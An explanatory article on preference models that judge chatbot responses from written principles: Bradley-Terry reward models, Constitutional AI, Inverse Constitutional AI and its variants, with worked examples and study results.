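# Preference models built from written principles: language-model and decision-tree judges

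## What is a preference model built from written principles?

A preference model takes two texts and predicts which one a person would prefer. AI developers build these models from records of people's choices, then use the models to train and grade chatbots. Most are neural networks whose inner workings nobody can read. A principle-based judge makes the same kind of prediction by applying a list of reasons, written in ordinary language, for preferring one text to another. Researchers call the list a constitution and each sentence in it a principle.

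Both kinds of model use comparisons between responses as their data. In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and whether the shirt can go in the dryer afterwards. Response A says in two sentences to blot the stain, then soak the shirt in cold water with dish soap, but it doesn't address the dryer. Response B gives six numbered steps and ends with a warning that heat sets any remaining stain. A human rater picks B. The dataset then contains the prompt, the two responses and the label, B.

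That letter doesn't show why the rater picked B. The rater may have picked it because it dealt with the dryer, because numbered steps are easy to follow, or because six steps looked like more effort than two sentences. All of these differences favour B, so this comparison cannot separate them. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) describe the general problem in *From Weights to Words*. Options differ along many dimensions at once, possibly thousands, and a choice alone seldom shows which of them mattered. Their example is a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Anyone would guess that small classes influenced the choice and that Brown's earlier place in the alphabet did not, but that guess rests on what people already know about students, since the choice itself fits both explanations.

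Labels can also be unreliable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats them as judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure, so two reasonable raters may disagree about the same pair, and a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which raters sometimes favoured assertiveness or correct grammar over truth. If the people rating laundry advice mostly rewarded length, a chatbot trained on their labels would learn to pad its answers, and the column of As and Bs would not show that length was the reason for their choices.

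### The usual model: one score per response

The standard way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden positive strength $p$, and that the probability of a rater preferring A is $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Strengths that must stay positive are awkward to learn, so engineers write each one as $p = e^r$, where the score $r$ can be any number. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ then gives the form that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives for training chatbots:

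$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(r_B - r_A)}$$

The scores come from a neural network, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human comparisons, the researchers took the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and added a layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into a score. Researchers call this kind of model a reward model because the score is used as the reward when training a chatbot.

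Suppose the network gives response A a score of 0.4 and response B a score of 1.2. The probability that the rater prefers A is then $1/(1+e^{0.8})$, or about 0.31, and the probability for B is 0.69. Only the difference between the scores matters, so 100.4 and 101.2 would give the same probabilities. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the rater's choice. Here the rater picked B, so the penalty is 0.37; if the rater had picked A, it would be 1.17. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on score differences, and for that reason warns against reading a score as an absolute measure of quality. A better check is how often the network ranks unseen pairs correctly.

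A model like this can predict preferences quite well without explaining them. Response B's score of 1.2 doesn't show whether the dryer warning or the numbering raised it. Training rewards a wider gap between the winner's and loser's scores, and giving weight to any feature that tends to accompany winning will widen that gap. An engineer could edit response B one feature at a time and see how the score changes, but would first have to guess which features to try.

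Some newer reward models write a critique before they give a score. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) call these models generative and those that output only a number discriminative. People can read the critique, but it covers only one pair of responses, and the model may apply different criteria to the next pair.

### Writing the criteria down

A constitution fixes the criteria in advance. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. Some principles concern surface form, such as "Select the response that uses bullet points for clarity." Others require more judgment, such as "Select the response that answers all parts of the instruction explicitly and precisely."

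The name comes from the training method in *Constitutional AI*. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a chatbot at the AI company Anthropic to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label harm. They wrote 16 principles and had a language model pick the better of two responses according to one of them, which produced 182,831 labelled comparisons. They then trained an ordinary score-giving preference model on these and 135,296 comparisons in which people had judged helpfulness. The principles shaped the labels, but the final preference model was still a neural network that nobody could interpret.

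Bai and colleagues were partly motivated by wanting to make it easier to see what a chatbot is trained to do. Training from human feedback typically takes tens of thousands of labels, and they observed that publishing these reveals little about the training goals because no one can summarise so many choices. Their sixteen written principles fit on a page, though they acknowledged choosing them in a fairly ad hoc way, for research purposes.

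Findeis and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from labels to principles. Given an existing set of labels, the task is to find a short constitution that lets a language model reproduce as many of them as possible. They called both the task and their algorithm for it Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI). Anthropic's 16 principles laid down what a good answer should be like, whereas a constitution extracted from labels is a hypothesis, which may be wrong, about what a group of raters actually rewarded.

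### Discoverer, annotator model and executor

Clifford and colleagues divide the steps from labels to a verdict among three roles. The wine-stain comparison can go through all three.

The discoverer is a language model that reads a comparison together with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice. Clifford and colleagues instructed it to write principles of at most 20 words, grounded in concrete differences between the two responses but general enough to apply to other prompts. Given the wine-stain comparison, it might propose "Select the response that answers every part of the question" and "Select the response that uses a numbered list". It will propose other principles from other comparisons, such as one favouring short answers and one favouring a concrete code example. Suppose these four principles make up the constitution.

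The annotator model is a language model that applies each principle to each comparison without access to the label. Each time, it returns a vote of A, B or "not applicable". On the wine-stain comparison, the principles about answering every part and about numbered lists each get a vote for B, and the principle about short answers gets a vote for A. The principle about code gets "not applicable" because neither response contains any.

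The executor produces the final verdict. The simplest kind counts votes, and here B wins by two to one, which matches the rater's label. An executor can also be a decision tree fitted to past votes, or a language model that ignores the votes and reads the whole constitution alongside the two responses. The choice of executor can change the verdict. For example, a rule that put the principle about short answers ahead of the others would have picked A from the same four votes. For this reason, Clifford and colleagues treat a constitution and its executor as one system and attribute any accuracy to the pair.

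A fair test would use comparisons that the discoverer had never read, because a principle made to fit the wine-stain comparison will agree with its label.

### Coverage and principle accuracy

Two numbers describe a single principle. Coverage is the share of comparisons on which the annotator model votes A or B for it. Principle accuracy is the share of those votes that match the rater's label; comparisons marked "not applicable" drop out of the count. Suppose the annotator model applies the four principles to ten labelled comparisons, with the wine stain among them:

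| Principle: select the response that... | Vote on the wine-stain comparison | Votes cast in ten comparisons | Votes matching the label | Coverage | Principle accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| answers every part of the question | B | 8 | 5 | 80% | 63% |
| uses a numbered list | B | 4 | 3 | 40% | 75% |
| keeps the answer short | A | 9 | 4 | 90% | 44% |
| gives a concrete code example | N/A | 1 | 1 | 10% | 100% |

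The perfect score in the last row rests on one vote, so it is very weak evidence that the principle is good. Real constitutions contain many such principles. In one run reported by Clifford and colleagues, DeepSeek v3.1 Chat extracted principles from AlpacaEval, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers. The 30 principles selected for the constitution had a median coverage of 0.4% of the 520 training comparisons, or about two comparisons, and a median accuracy of 100%. Their mean accuracy fell from 88% in training to 59% on comparisons held back for testing. Most of their apparent quality had come from principles that fitted one or two cases.

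Findeis and colleagues got more meaningful numbers by measuring a set of principles on thousands of human comparisons, using GPT-4o-mini to cast the votes. They use "relevance" for what Clifford and colleagues call "coverage". The principle favouring a numbered list applied to 12% of the AlpacaEval comparisons and matched the raters 73% of the time. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on chatbot answers, it applied to 46% of comparisons and matched the raters 62% of the time. A principle favouring the overly lengthy response applied to 97% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons, but the tendency was weak, matching the raters 57% of the time.

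Accuracy far below 50% is also informative. In the same Chatbot Arena data, the principle of selecting the overly general and vague response had an accuracy of 27%, so where it applied, raters preferred the other response 73% of the time. The reversed principle would be one of the better ones on the list. A principle with accuracy near 50% is useless because its votes predict the label about as well as chance.

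Neither number determines how good the whole judge will be, because two high-scoring principles can be near-duplicates, and then the second adds almost nothing.

### What the judges are for

The most obvious use of a principle-based judge is to predict which answers people would prefer. Human raters are slow and expensive, and Zhong and colleagues describe how engineers instead use scores from reward models to select training data, give a chatbot feedback while it learns, and choose among its candidate answers once it is in service. A principle-based judge could do any of this. Findeis and colleagues had in mind cases where labels are scarce, and in one experiment they extracted constitutions from only 65 comparisons before applying them to new ones.

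Bai and colleagues used the predictions as training labels, partly for speed. When developers change their minds about how a chatbot should behave, they can rewrite a principle and have a model relabel the comparisons instead of collecting new judgments from people.

A constitution can also describe what raters reward, which an ordinary reward model does not do. Before training on a dataset, someone can read the extracted principles and see, for example, that the raters preferred padded answers. A reader who objects to a principle can delete it, which is hard to do with a preference encoded in a few billion network weights. Findeis and colleagues tried "personal constitutions" for two Chatbot Arena users, based on 9 and 12 comparisons respectively. Each constitution helped a language model match its own user's choices but transferred poorly to the other user.

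Some evidence from a related method suggests that corrections of this kind help. Wojtowicz and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry model but base it on a small set of dimensions named in plain language. After each choice, participants saw what the model had inferred about them and could amend it. In two experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449, these amendments could improve the model's predictions of choices not used to fit it.

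A principle can predict raters' choices by correlating with them for any reason, but it explains those choices only if it influenced the raters. Findeis and colleagues say explicitly that their method cannot show this influence, because it finds only correlations and several different constitutions may fit the same data equally well. They also grant that a black-box reward model may be the better tool where only accuracy matters. Still, they see a use for principles that merely correlate. Some of the constitutions they extracted from AlpacaEval included a preference for verbose or redundant responses. Probably no rater meant to reward redundancy, but a chatbot trained on those labels could still learn it, which they consider reason enough to re-examine the data.

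## Where do the principles come from?

The wine-stain example used four principles without explaining where they came from. People can write the principles themselves, or a language model can propose them after reading labelled comparisons.

### Principles written by people

A principle is easy to write, but finding out how it affects a chatbot requires training the chatbot on it, which is slow and expensive. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tried a cheaper test before any training, checking how often applying a principle selects the response that people chose.

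The researchers gathered 495 statements about good behaviour from sources including 58 principles that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude, a public consultation in the United States, and psychologists' questionnaires on human values. They kept 185 and had a language model rewrite each as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". Llama-3-8B, a small open model, then applied every principle to 1,800 conversations in which people had already chosen between two responses, producing 333,000 verdicts.

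The average principle matched the human choice 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best principle overall reached 62.5% and the worst 51.1%. In the conversations about helpfulness, "Choose the response that provides the better answer" was one of the highest-scoring principles, at 68.5%. It doesn't explain the human choices, because the model has to use its own idea of "better".

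Two of the researchers also labelled each principle by its wording. A positive principle describes what a response should be ("most reliable"), and a negative one describes what it should avoid ("least unreliable"). The odds of matching the human choice were 1.27 times as high for positive principles as for negative ones. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe this as 27% more likely, which overstates the difference because odds aren't probabilities. If negative principles matched 55% of choices, an odds ratio of 1.27 would put positive ones at about 61%. Principles about what a response does also did slightly better than principles about character traits (the odds ratio for traits was 0.95).

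The wording may not have caused the difference. The researchers compared principles that happened to be positive with others that happened to be negative, rather than writing each principle both ways, and several of the negative ones cover narrow matters such as avoiding medical advice. Their prompt also made Llama answer A or B even when a principle didn't apply. Llama had to use a principle against financial advice to pick a winner even when the conversation was about baking, so it's unsurprising that this principle matched people only 51.3% of the time.

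Long lists also tend to contain redundant principles. To shorten them, Kyrychenko and colleagues borrowed methods that psychologists use to trim questionnaires. If two principles lead to the same choice across many conversations, they are probably measuring the same thing. Each principle becomes a point in a graph, with stronger links between principles whose choices correlate more strongly. The procedure removes near-duplicates and looks for clusters of linked principles. It keeps a principle if it has reasonably strong links to others and stays in the same cluster when the analysis is repeated on resampled conversations. This cut the 185 principles to 14, and Anthropic's 58 to 15. The method can run without human labels, because its only required input is which response each principle favours, but it then detects redundancy without measuring whether a principle predicts what people want.

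The researchers then trained two versions of a Llama-3-8B chatbot on 11,230 conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data, one with all 58 Anthropic principles and one with the 15. A separate copy of Llama compared their answers with the original chatbot's, one principle at a time. The trained models did best on concrete, negatively framed cautions and worst on positive, abstract ideals, although the ideals had matched human preferences better than the cautions had. Caution about medical advice had been nearly useless for predicting people's choices (51.3%), but the trained models' answers won 62% and 63% of the comparisons on that principle. Respect for human rights had been among the better predictors in the harmlessness conversations (61.6%), but the trained models won only 34% and 31% of the comparisons on it.

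Kyrychenko and colleagues suspect that models learn clear, action-based rules more easily than ideals. They may be right, but the pattern has exceptions. A principle they had labelled negative, about showing ethical awareness without sounding condescending, had the lowest win rates on the list, 23% and 21%. The cautions and the ideals also mostly fell into different topic clusters, so subject may matter as much as wording. Across all 58 principles, the trained models won only about 46% of the time against the chatbot they started from.

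The shortened list did little harm. The model trained on 15 principles resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training) better than the model trained on 58, scoring 0.68 against 0.58, and the two were about level on misuse and general knowledge. But a principle can evidently work well for training a chatbot without predicting people's choices, so for prediction it makes sense to start from the choices themselves.

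### Extracting principles from labels

Findeis and colleagues state the extraction task as an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \big\{\text{agreement}(p_o,\ p_M(c))\ \text{ subject to }\ |c| \le n\big\}$$

Here $c$ is a constitution, $|c|$ is the number of principles in it, and $n$ is the maximum allowed. The raters' original labels are $p_o$, and $p_M(c)$ are the labels that a language model $M$ produces when it judges the same comparisons with the constitution in its prompt. Agreement is the percentage of comparisons on which the two sets of labels match. Without the limit $n$, a constitution could contain a separate rule for every comparison, which would reproduce the labels without explaining them.

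Trying every possible list is hopeless. With 100 candidate principles there are about 75 million ways to choose five, and scoring each choice would mean having the model judge the whole dataset again. ICAI takes a shortcut and tests principles individually. It has five steps:

1. Generate. The discoverer proposes several principles for each comparison, by default from two different prompts, because the prompt affects what kind of principle comes out (specific or general, positive or negative).
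2. Cluster. Different comparisons often yield nearly the same principle. An embedding model converts each principle to a list of numbers, so that principles with similar meanings lie close together, and a standard algorithm called k-means sorts them into a fixed number of clusters.
3. Sample. ICAI picks one principle at random from each cluster and drops the rest.
4. Test. The annotator model votes on every comparison for each remaining principle. To save money it handles many principles in one prompt, which carries some risk that one answer influences the next.
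5. Filter. ICAI removes principles that do more harm than good and, by default, any with coverage below 10%. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top $n$.

The number of clusters in the second step should be chosen with some care. If there are too few, a good principle may share a cluster with a bad one and never be tested, but if there are too many, duplicates will be tested too.

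The ranking is easy to work out for the ten comparisons in the earlier table. The principle about answering every part of the question had five correct votes and three incorrect ones, for a net score of 2. The numbered-list principle also scores 2, from three correct and one incorrect. The code principle scores 1, and the principle favouring short answers scores −1, so it drops out. (The code principle survives the coverage filter only because one vote in ten is exactly 10%. In a dataset of realistic size, a principle with one vote would go.)

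For a dataset of $N$ comparisons, the net score is

$$N \times \text{coverage} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$$

so a broad principle can outrank a more accurate one. In the Chatbot Arena figures given earlier, the principle favouring overly lengthy responses had 97% coverage and 57% accuracy, which comes to about 136 net correct votes per thousand comparisons. The numbered-list principle was more accurate, at 62%, but with 46% coverage it nets only about 110. Near-duplicates can also rank high together, since each gets its score separately. ICAI has an optional extra step for this, which clusters the top principles again and keeps the best of each cluster, while Clifford and colleagues choose principles by how well they vote as a group.

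Findeis and colleagues first checked whether the procedure could recover rules they already knew. They built a dataset of 30 comparisons from three arbitrary preferences: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The extracted constitutions often came close to these rules. They also often came close when the labels favoured false, useless or impolite answers, which goes against what the language model has learned to prefer. So the method works when a few simple rules produced the labels, but human raters are unlikely to follow such simple rules.

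### Discarding and rewriting weak candidates

On real data, much of the trouble starts in the first step, because the discoverer processes one comparison at a time and tends to explain the choice by details specific to that comparison. Clifford and colleagues, for example, got the principle "Select the response that includes more specific hashtags" from AlpacaEval. That may well be why somebody preferred one social-media post to another, but it doesn't help compare answers to a question about laundry. The later steps of ICAI can drop such a principle but can't improve it.

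Their refinement, ICAI+, tests candidates early and rewrites the middling ones. It sets aside up to 100 labelled comparisons from the training data, and the annotator model applies each new candidate to them while a program keeps a running count. The thresholds vary slightly between models, but with GPT-4o the program discards a candidate if its coverage is below 2% after more than 50 comparisons, or if its accuracy is below 55% after more than four votes. A candidate with an accuracy of at least 65% needs no rewriting. If its accuracy is between 55% and 65%, the discoverer gets the principle back with a few comparisons it got wrong and a few it got right, and writes a new version, which returns to the pool for the same tests. The loop stops when 50 principles have passed.

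ICAI+ uses about 2,000 language-model calls to discover principles, compared with about 100 for ICAI. Clifford and colleagues kept the total compute similar by having ICAI+ produce 50 principles instead of ICAI's 100, which halved the compute needed for voting.

Early discarding saves money but must lose some good principles. The first accuracy check comes at a principle's fifth vote, and two or fewer correct votes are enough to discard it. If the votes are independent, a principle with a true accuracy of 65% has a 24% chance of doing that badly. This may not matter much, because the discoverer can always propose more principles.

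The rewriting prompt tells the discoverer to fix the errors while keeping the correct verdicts, by adding conditions or exceptions or by using more precise language. One principle from the ICAI+ constitution for AlpacaEval favours concrete details about features, but makes an exception for prompts that ask for a short or simplified answer. Unlike the hashtag principle, it could apply to a wide range of prompts, and it covers a case where the general rule would go wrong. But a model that has to account for a handful of counterexamples can also write exceptions that sound like qualifications and have no effect. Another principle in the same list favours accurate, actionable instructions unless correctness is the main concern, in which case it prioritises accuracy. It's hard to see what that exception changes, since the general rule already favours accuracy.

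Clifford and colleagues tested whether rewriting principles helped beyond discarding some of them. They drew two random sets of 12 from the principles ICAI+ had finally accepted, one of principles the discoverer had rewritten at least once and one of principles it had never rewritten. Averaged over all their models and datasets, a majority vote of ten principles from the rewritten set was significantly more accurate than a vote of ten from the other set. This is a reasonably demanding test, because the principles in the other set had also passed the filter without being rewritten.

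The effect on individual principles is less clear. In the DeepSeek run on AlpacaEval described earlier, ICAI+ raised the median training coverage from 0.4% to 6.2%. Its principles had a mean accuracy of 63% in training and 55% on new comparisons, compared with 59% on new comparisons for ICAI's principles. Training accuracy therefore overstated accuracy on new comparisons by much less than it had with ICAI, but the principles were no more accurate. Averaged over all runs, ICAI+ raised the accuracy of a language-model judge by only about one percentage point.

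The comparison may also slightly overstate ICAI+'s advantage. Findeis and colleagues' default filter removes any principle with coverage below 10%. Clifford and colleagues evidently didn't apply it in their version of ICAI, since the median coverage was 0.4%. The original algorithm would also have removed some of the narrow principles that ICAI+ avoids.

### Looking for patterns across comparisons

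Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found the same problem a year earlier. One principle they extracted with ICAI was to select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They also noticed that sampling at random from a cluster could keep a principle like this and discard a better one from the same cluster.

Their first revision of ICAI makes two small changes. It prompts for more general principles, and it keeps the principle nearest the centre of each cluster instead of a random one. The second revision groups the comparisons before generating any principles. For each comparison, it subtracts one response's embedding from the other's to represent how the responses differ. It does this with three embedding models, for content, style and sentiment, and clusters the differences. It then gives the discoverer three comparisons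 from the same cluster at once and prompts it for principles that explain all three, since these are less likely to depend on the topic of a single comparison.

They tested both revisions on three datasets. For the synthetic one, GPT-4o rewrote responses according to five known principles. For the second, they took pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings from 1 to 5, and kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points. The third was an ordinary sample of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. As a control, they also gave the judge an irrelevant constitution, with principles such as preferring cats to dogs. The table shows how often the judge matched the labels on test comparisons:

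| Dataset | Test comparisons | ICAI | First revision | Second revision | Irrelevant constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 50 | 92.00% | 94.00% | 93.00% | 62.50% |
| Large rating differences | 500 | 71.20% | 73.80% | 76.20% | 46.95% |
| Ordinary harmlessness data | 500 | 60.65% | 60.55% | 60.75% | 56.60% |

Henneking and Beger report improvements on all three datasets. The difference in the last row is a tenth of a percentage point, or half a comparison out of 500, which is well within the sampling error of about two points. On the synthetic data, a two-point difference is a single comparison. Only the middle row shows a meaningful gain, and the researchers had deliberately removed the close comparisons from that dataset.

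The last column is more worrying because, on the ordinary data, principles extracted from 1,000 comparisons beat principles about cats and dogs by only four points. Henneking and Beger point out that the two responses in this dataset often differ so subtly that people struggle to guess which one the rater preferred. If that's the reason, a better extraction algorithm won't help much, because the labels contain little information to extract.

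Adding UltraFeedback's numerical ratings to the prompt of the first revision was a simple change, but it raised accuracy on the middle dataset from 73.8% to 76.8%, slightly above the second revision, which uses clustering. Information about how strongly one response beat the other seems to help the discoverer identify the reasons for the preference.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses statistics rather than a language model to find the differences. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns to re-express an embedding as a combination of a few active features from a much larger set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can put into words, such as the use of several paragraphs with headers, an example from an earlier abstract on the method, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*. A second stage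 selects the features that predict the raters' choices. Across six datasets, five to ten of these features accounted for much of the preference signal.

The later version covers seven datasets and separates the preferences a dataset could measure from those its raters expressed. For example, if no two responses in a dataset differ in humour, its labels can't show whether the raters like jokes. Coverage gives similar information in ICAI, but only about principles that the discoverer proposed.

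### Asking people for their reasons

All of these methods infer the reason for a preference from the label alone. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, show how easily that inference can go wrong. In their example, a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses ask politely for clarification, and the rater prefers the second, which is longer and names the two words it can't interpret. The rater's written explanation was about tone. The first response asked the user to rephrase in English, which the rater found snarky and dismissive. Given only the label, a method might well have proposed a principle about detail instead.

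Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), takes half of its principles from explanations like this one, which raters wrote for a public dataset called HelpSteer2. The other half comes from PRISM, a dataset whose participants described in a survey, before talking to any chatbot, what principles they thought AI should follow. Bell and colleagues wanted this second source because people who compare answers from a well-behaved chatbot rarely have a reason to mention safety. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 explanations and 11.5% of the PRISM statements, and words related to safety appeared in 2.5% and 10.7%.

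For the HelpSteer2 half, a language model turns each explanation into a general principle, and a clustering algorithm groups principles with similar embeddings. GCAI then has a language model summarise the five principles nearest each group's centre, whereas ICAI would keep one principle from each group at random. GCAI scores each summary by dividing its correct votes by its total votes plus nine. The added nine penalises rare principles, so one about hashtags would be unlikely to be selected. One correct vote out of one scores 0.10, while 60 out of 100 scores 0.55.

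The PRISM statements have no labels to test against. GCAI clusters them to try to keep different groups' values represented, then favours the clusters whose statements are most similar, on the theory that similarity indicates consensus. Bell and colleagues call similarity a soft proxy for consensus, and say the people affected should discuss and ratify a constitution before anyone uses it.

A survey compared a ten-principle GCAI constitution with a ten-principle ICAI constitution. Of the 51 people who saw both, 41 preferred the GCAI constitution for themselves and 10 preferred the ICAI one. For governing AI across the United States, 40 preferred the GCAI constitution and 10 the ICAI one, with one tie. More people also rated the GCAI constitution as better grounded morally (43 to 2), more coherent (25 to 9) and more acceptable to a diverse community (25 to 10), though many rated the two equally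 on coherence and acceptability.

Another 50 people rated principles one at a time, without seeing the full lists, and the GCAI list's advantage disappeared. The ICAI principles scored slightly higher on average on every measure, with the largest gap on fairness (4.33 against 4.08 out of 5). Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation may be that people notice what a list leaves out only when they see all of it. Nearly all the ICAI principles are variations on giving a clear, detailed, relevant answer. Each is hard to object to, but together they leave out honesty, bias and harm, which the GCAI list covers.

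The GCAI constitution also drew on the PRISM statements and the ICAI one didn't, so it is difficult to say what the raters' reasons contributed. The principles about harm and impartiality look much more like PRISM material than like comments on individual answers. The survey also measured whether people approve of a constitution, which is different from whether it predicts their choices, since a rater may sincerely endorse impartiality and still pick the longer answer.

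Bell and colleagues also trained a Mistral-7B model on each constitution. The two models scored almost the same on a test of general knowledge (62.4% for GCAI and 62.1% for ICAI) and on a test of social bias, but they differed on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The GCAI model's responses contained harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of cases and attempts to reduce harm or redirect the user in 75%. Both figures were 37% for the ICAI model. The researchers coded the responses themselves, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but a gap in this direction is to be expected because only one of the two constitutions mentions harm.

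## How does a language model apply a constitution to a comparison?

A language model can act as the executor, reading the whole constitution alongside the two responses and giving a single verdict. It can also act as the annotator model, casting a separate vote for each principle, with something else combining the votes. Either way, the result depends on the wording of the prompt, especially its instructions for cases the principles don't settle. These cases are common because many extracted principles apply to only a few comparisons.

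### One verdict from the whole list

The whole-list prompt in Clifford and colleagues describes the model as an impartial judge, shows it the user's question, both responses and the constitution, and asks which response is better overall based on the principles. The model may reply only "A" or "B". The prompt doesn't rank the principles or say what to do when they conflict or when none of them applies.

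Suppose a model receives the wine-stain comparison with the four principles from the earlier example and replies "B". It may have counted two principles for B and one against, decided that ignoring the dryer question outweighed everything else, or preferred B regardless of the list. We can't tell which from the reply, just as we couldn't tell the human rater's reasons from the original label, although we do know which principles were in the prompt.

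Findeis and colleagues wrote two versions of the prompt for their judge model, and both require it to follow the rules if they apply and to choose at random if they don't. The second version repeats the instruction to choose at random and adds that the model must not follow its own opinion. They used this version for the constitutions of individual users and demographic groups, because these may differ only slightly and the model's general idea of a good answer could hide the differences.

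They describe the first version as letting the model use what it has learned about human preferences to fill gaps in the constitution. This is hard to reconcile with that version's instruction to choose at random. Perhaps they meant gaps in the meaning of a vague rule, such as what counts as "helpful", but the prompt doesn't distinguish these from other gaps.

It matters a good deal how the model fills the gaps. Suppose a constitution settles 60% of comparisons and is right on 70% of those. If the model guesses on the remaining 40%, its expected reconstruction accuracy is

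$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 62\%$$

If it uses its own judgment there instead, and that judgment is right 65% of the time, the total rises to 68%, even though the constitution is the same. The first figure is a fairer measure of what the constitution contributes, while the second is more useful to someone who only wants good predictions.

A model told to choose at random when no rule applies may not do so. Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels in samples of AlpacaEval, had GPT-4o extract constitutions from them, and gave these constitutions to two models. On new comparisons with reversed labels, GPT-4o matched 66% of the labels and GPT-3.5-Turbo matched 39%. The constitutions evidently contained usable rules, since GPT-4o did well with them. A model that followed those rules where they applied and guessed elsewhere should have scored above 50%, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's own preferences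 must have decided many of the comparisons.

Even a model that follows instructions well would have difficulty choosing at random. Clifford and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of zero, where a model always gives its most probable answer, so a supposedly random choice would normally come out the same every time. It would be more reliable to let the model reply that no rule applies and have ordinary code flip a coin.

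### A vote for each principle

Voting prompts have an option for rules that don't apply, but they discourage its use to different degrees. The prompt in Findeis and colleagues shows the model two samples and a numbered list of rules, and asks which sample to select under each rule. The model should answer "None" if a rule doesn't apply to the two samples, but it may not declare a tie, and it should vote on every rule even when unsure.

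Clifford and colleagues discourage abstention more strongly. They instruct the model to be decisive and to use "None" only if the rule "truly cannot apply to either text". When uncertain, the model should choose the sample that "fits better overall".

Clifford and colleagues' definition of "not applicable" conflicts with their prompt when both responses satisfy a principle about equally well. Suppose two sets of laundry instructions are both numbered lists, one with six steps and the other with five. The definition includes ties, so the numbered-list principle should get no vote. But the prompt suggests that the principle is applicable, because a rule about numbered lists clearly can apply to both texts.

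Forced votes of this kind change a principle's coverage and accuracy. Suppose that in 40 of 100 comparisons only one response has a numbered list, and that the principle matches the rater in 30 of those 40. Coverage is 40% and principle accuracy is 75%. Now suppose the annotator model also has to vote on 40 comparisons where both responses have lists, and that it does no better than chance, getting 20 right and 20 wrong. Coverage doubles to 80% and accuracy falls to 62.5% (50 correct votes out of 80), even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

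Correct votes outnumber incorrect ones by 20 in both cases, so ICAI's ranking of principles should be fairly resistant to this effect. Coverage and accuracy thresholds are not resistant to it, so coverage figures from studies with different prompts may not be comparable. The extreme case is Kyrychenko and colleagues' prompt, which has no "not applicable" option and therefore gives every principle full coverage.

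The phrase "fits better overall" may also lead a model that can't determine which response is more concise to vote for the one it rates higher in general. If this happens for many principles, their votes will agree with one another, and often with the human rater, for reasons unrelated to the principles.

Clifford and colleagues' voting template also has no separate place for the user's question, although their whole-list template does. The samples may include the question, as they do in a worked example in one of Findeis and colleagues' other prompts. If they don't, the annotator model has to guess what the user asked before it can vote on a principle about answering every part of the question. It also needs the question to apply many of the rewritten ICAI+ principles, because they make exceptions for prompts that ask for brevity or a simplified format.

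Both research groups put several principles in each voting prompt. Findeis and colleagues expected that one answer would be less likely to influence the next when the model chose between two texts than when it gave numerical ratings, and they considered their results reliable enough.

Despite these problems, voting provides a record of how the model applied each principle to each comparison, which a single verdict can't. Someone who disagrees with the final verdict can look for the vote that went wrong. The record is incomplete because it doesn't show why the model voted as it did, such as why it chose B on the principle about answering every part of the question.

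### Labels as probabilities

When Bai and colleagues produced their training labels for *Constitutional AI*, they drew just one of their 16 principles at random for each comparison.

They gave a language model the conversation, the principle and the two responses, marked (A) and (B), and ended the prompt with "The answer is:". They also put several worked examples at the start, each with its own randomly drawn principle. They then measured how probable the model considered each of the two possible answers, and divided by the sum of the two so that they added up to one:

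$$q_A = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A})+P(\text{B})}$$

Suppose someone asks how to stop a neighbour's dog from barking at night. Response A suggests talking to the owner, and response B suggests slipping the dog a sedative. Under a principle that Bai and colleagues used, the model must choose the response that is less harmful and more like what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. If the model gives "(A)" a probability of 0.42 and "(B)" a probability of 0.14, with the remainder spread over other continuations, then $q_A = 0.42/0.56 = 0.75$. This is a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that A won.

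The preference model then learns to reproduce the 0.75. If it gives A a probability of $p$, the standard penalty for a soft label is

$$-0.75 \ln p - 0.25 \ln(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.75$ the penalty is 0.56, and at $p = 0.95$ it rises to 0.79, so training discourages the preference model from being more confident than the label. The ideal gap between the two responses' Bradley-Terry scores is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. With a hard label, the penalty is $-\ln p$, which falls from 0.29 to 0.05 over the same range and keeps falling as the gap grows.

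Soft labels led to much better results than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspected that this was because the model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of about 75% were right about 75% of the time. They checked the calibration on a set of questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and found it reasonably good.

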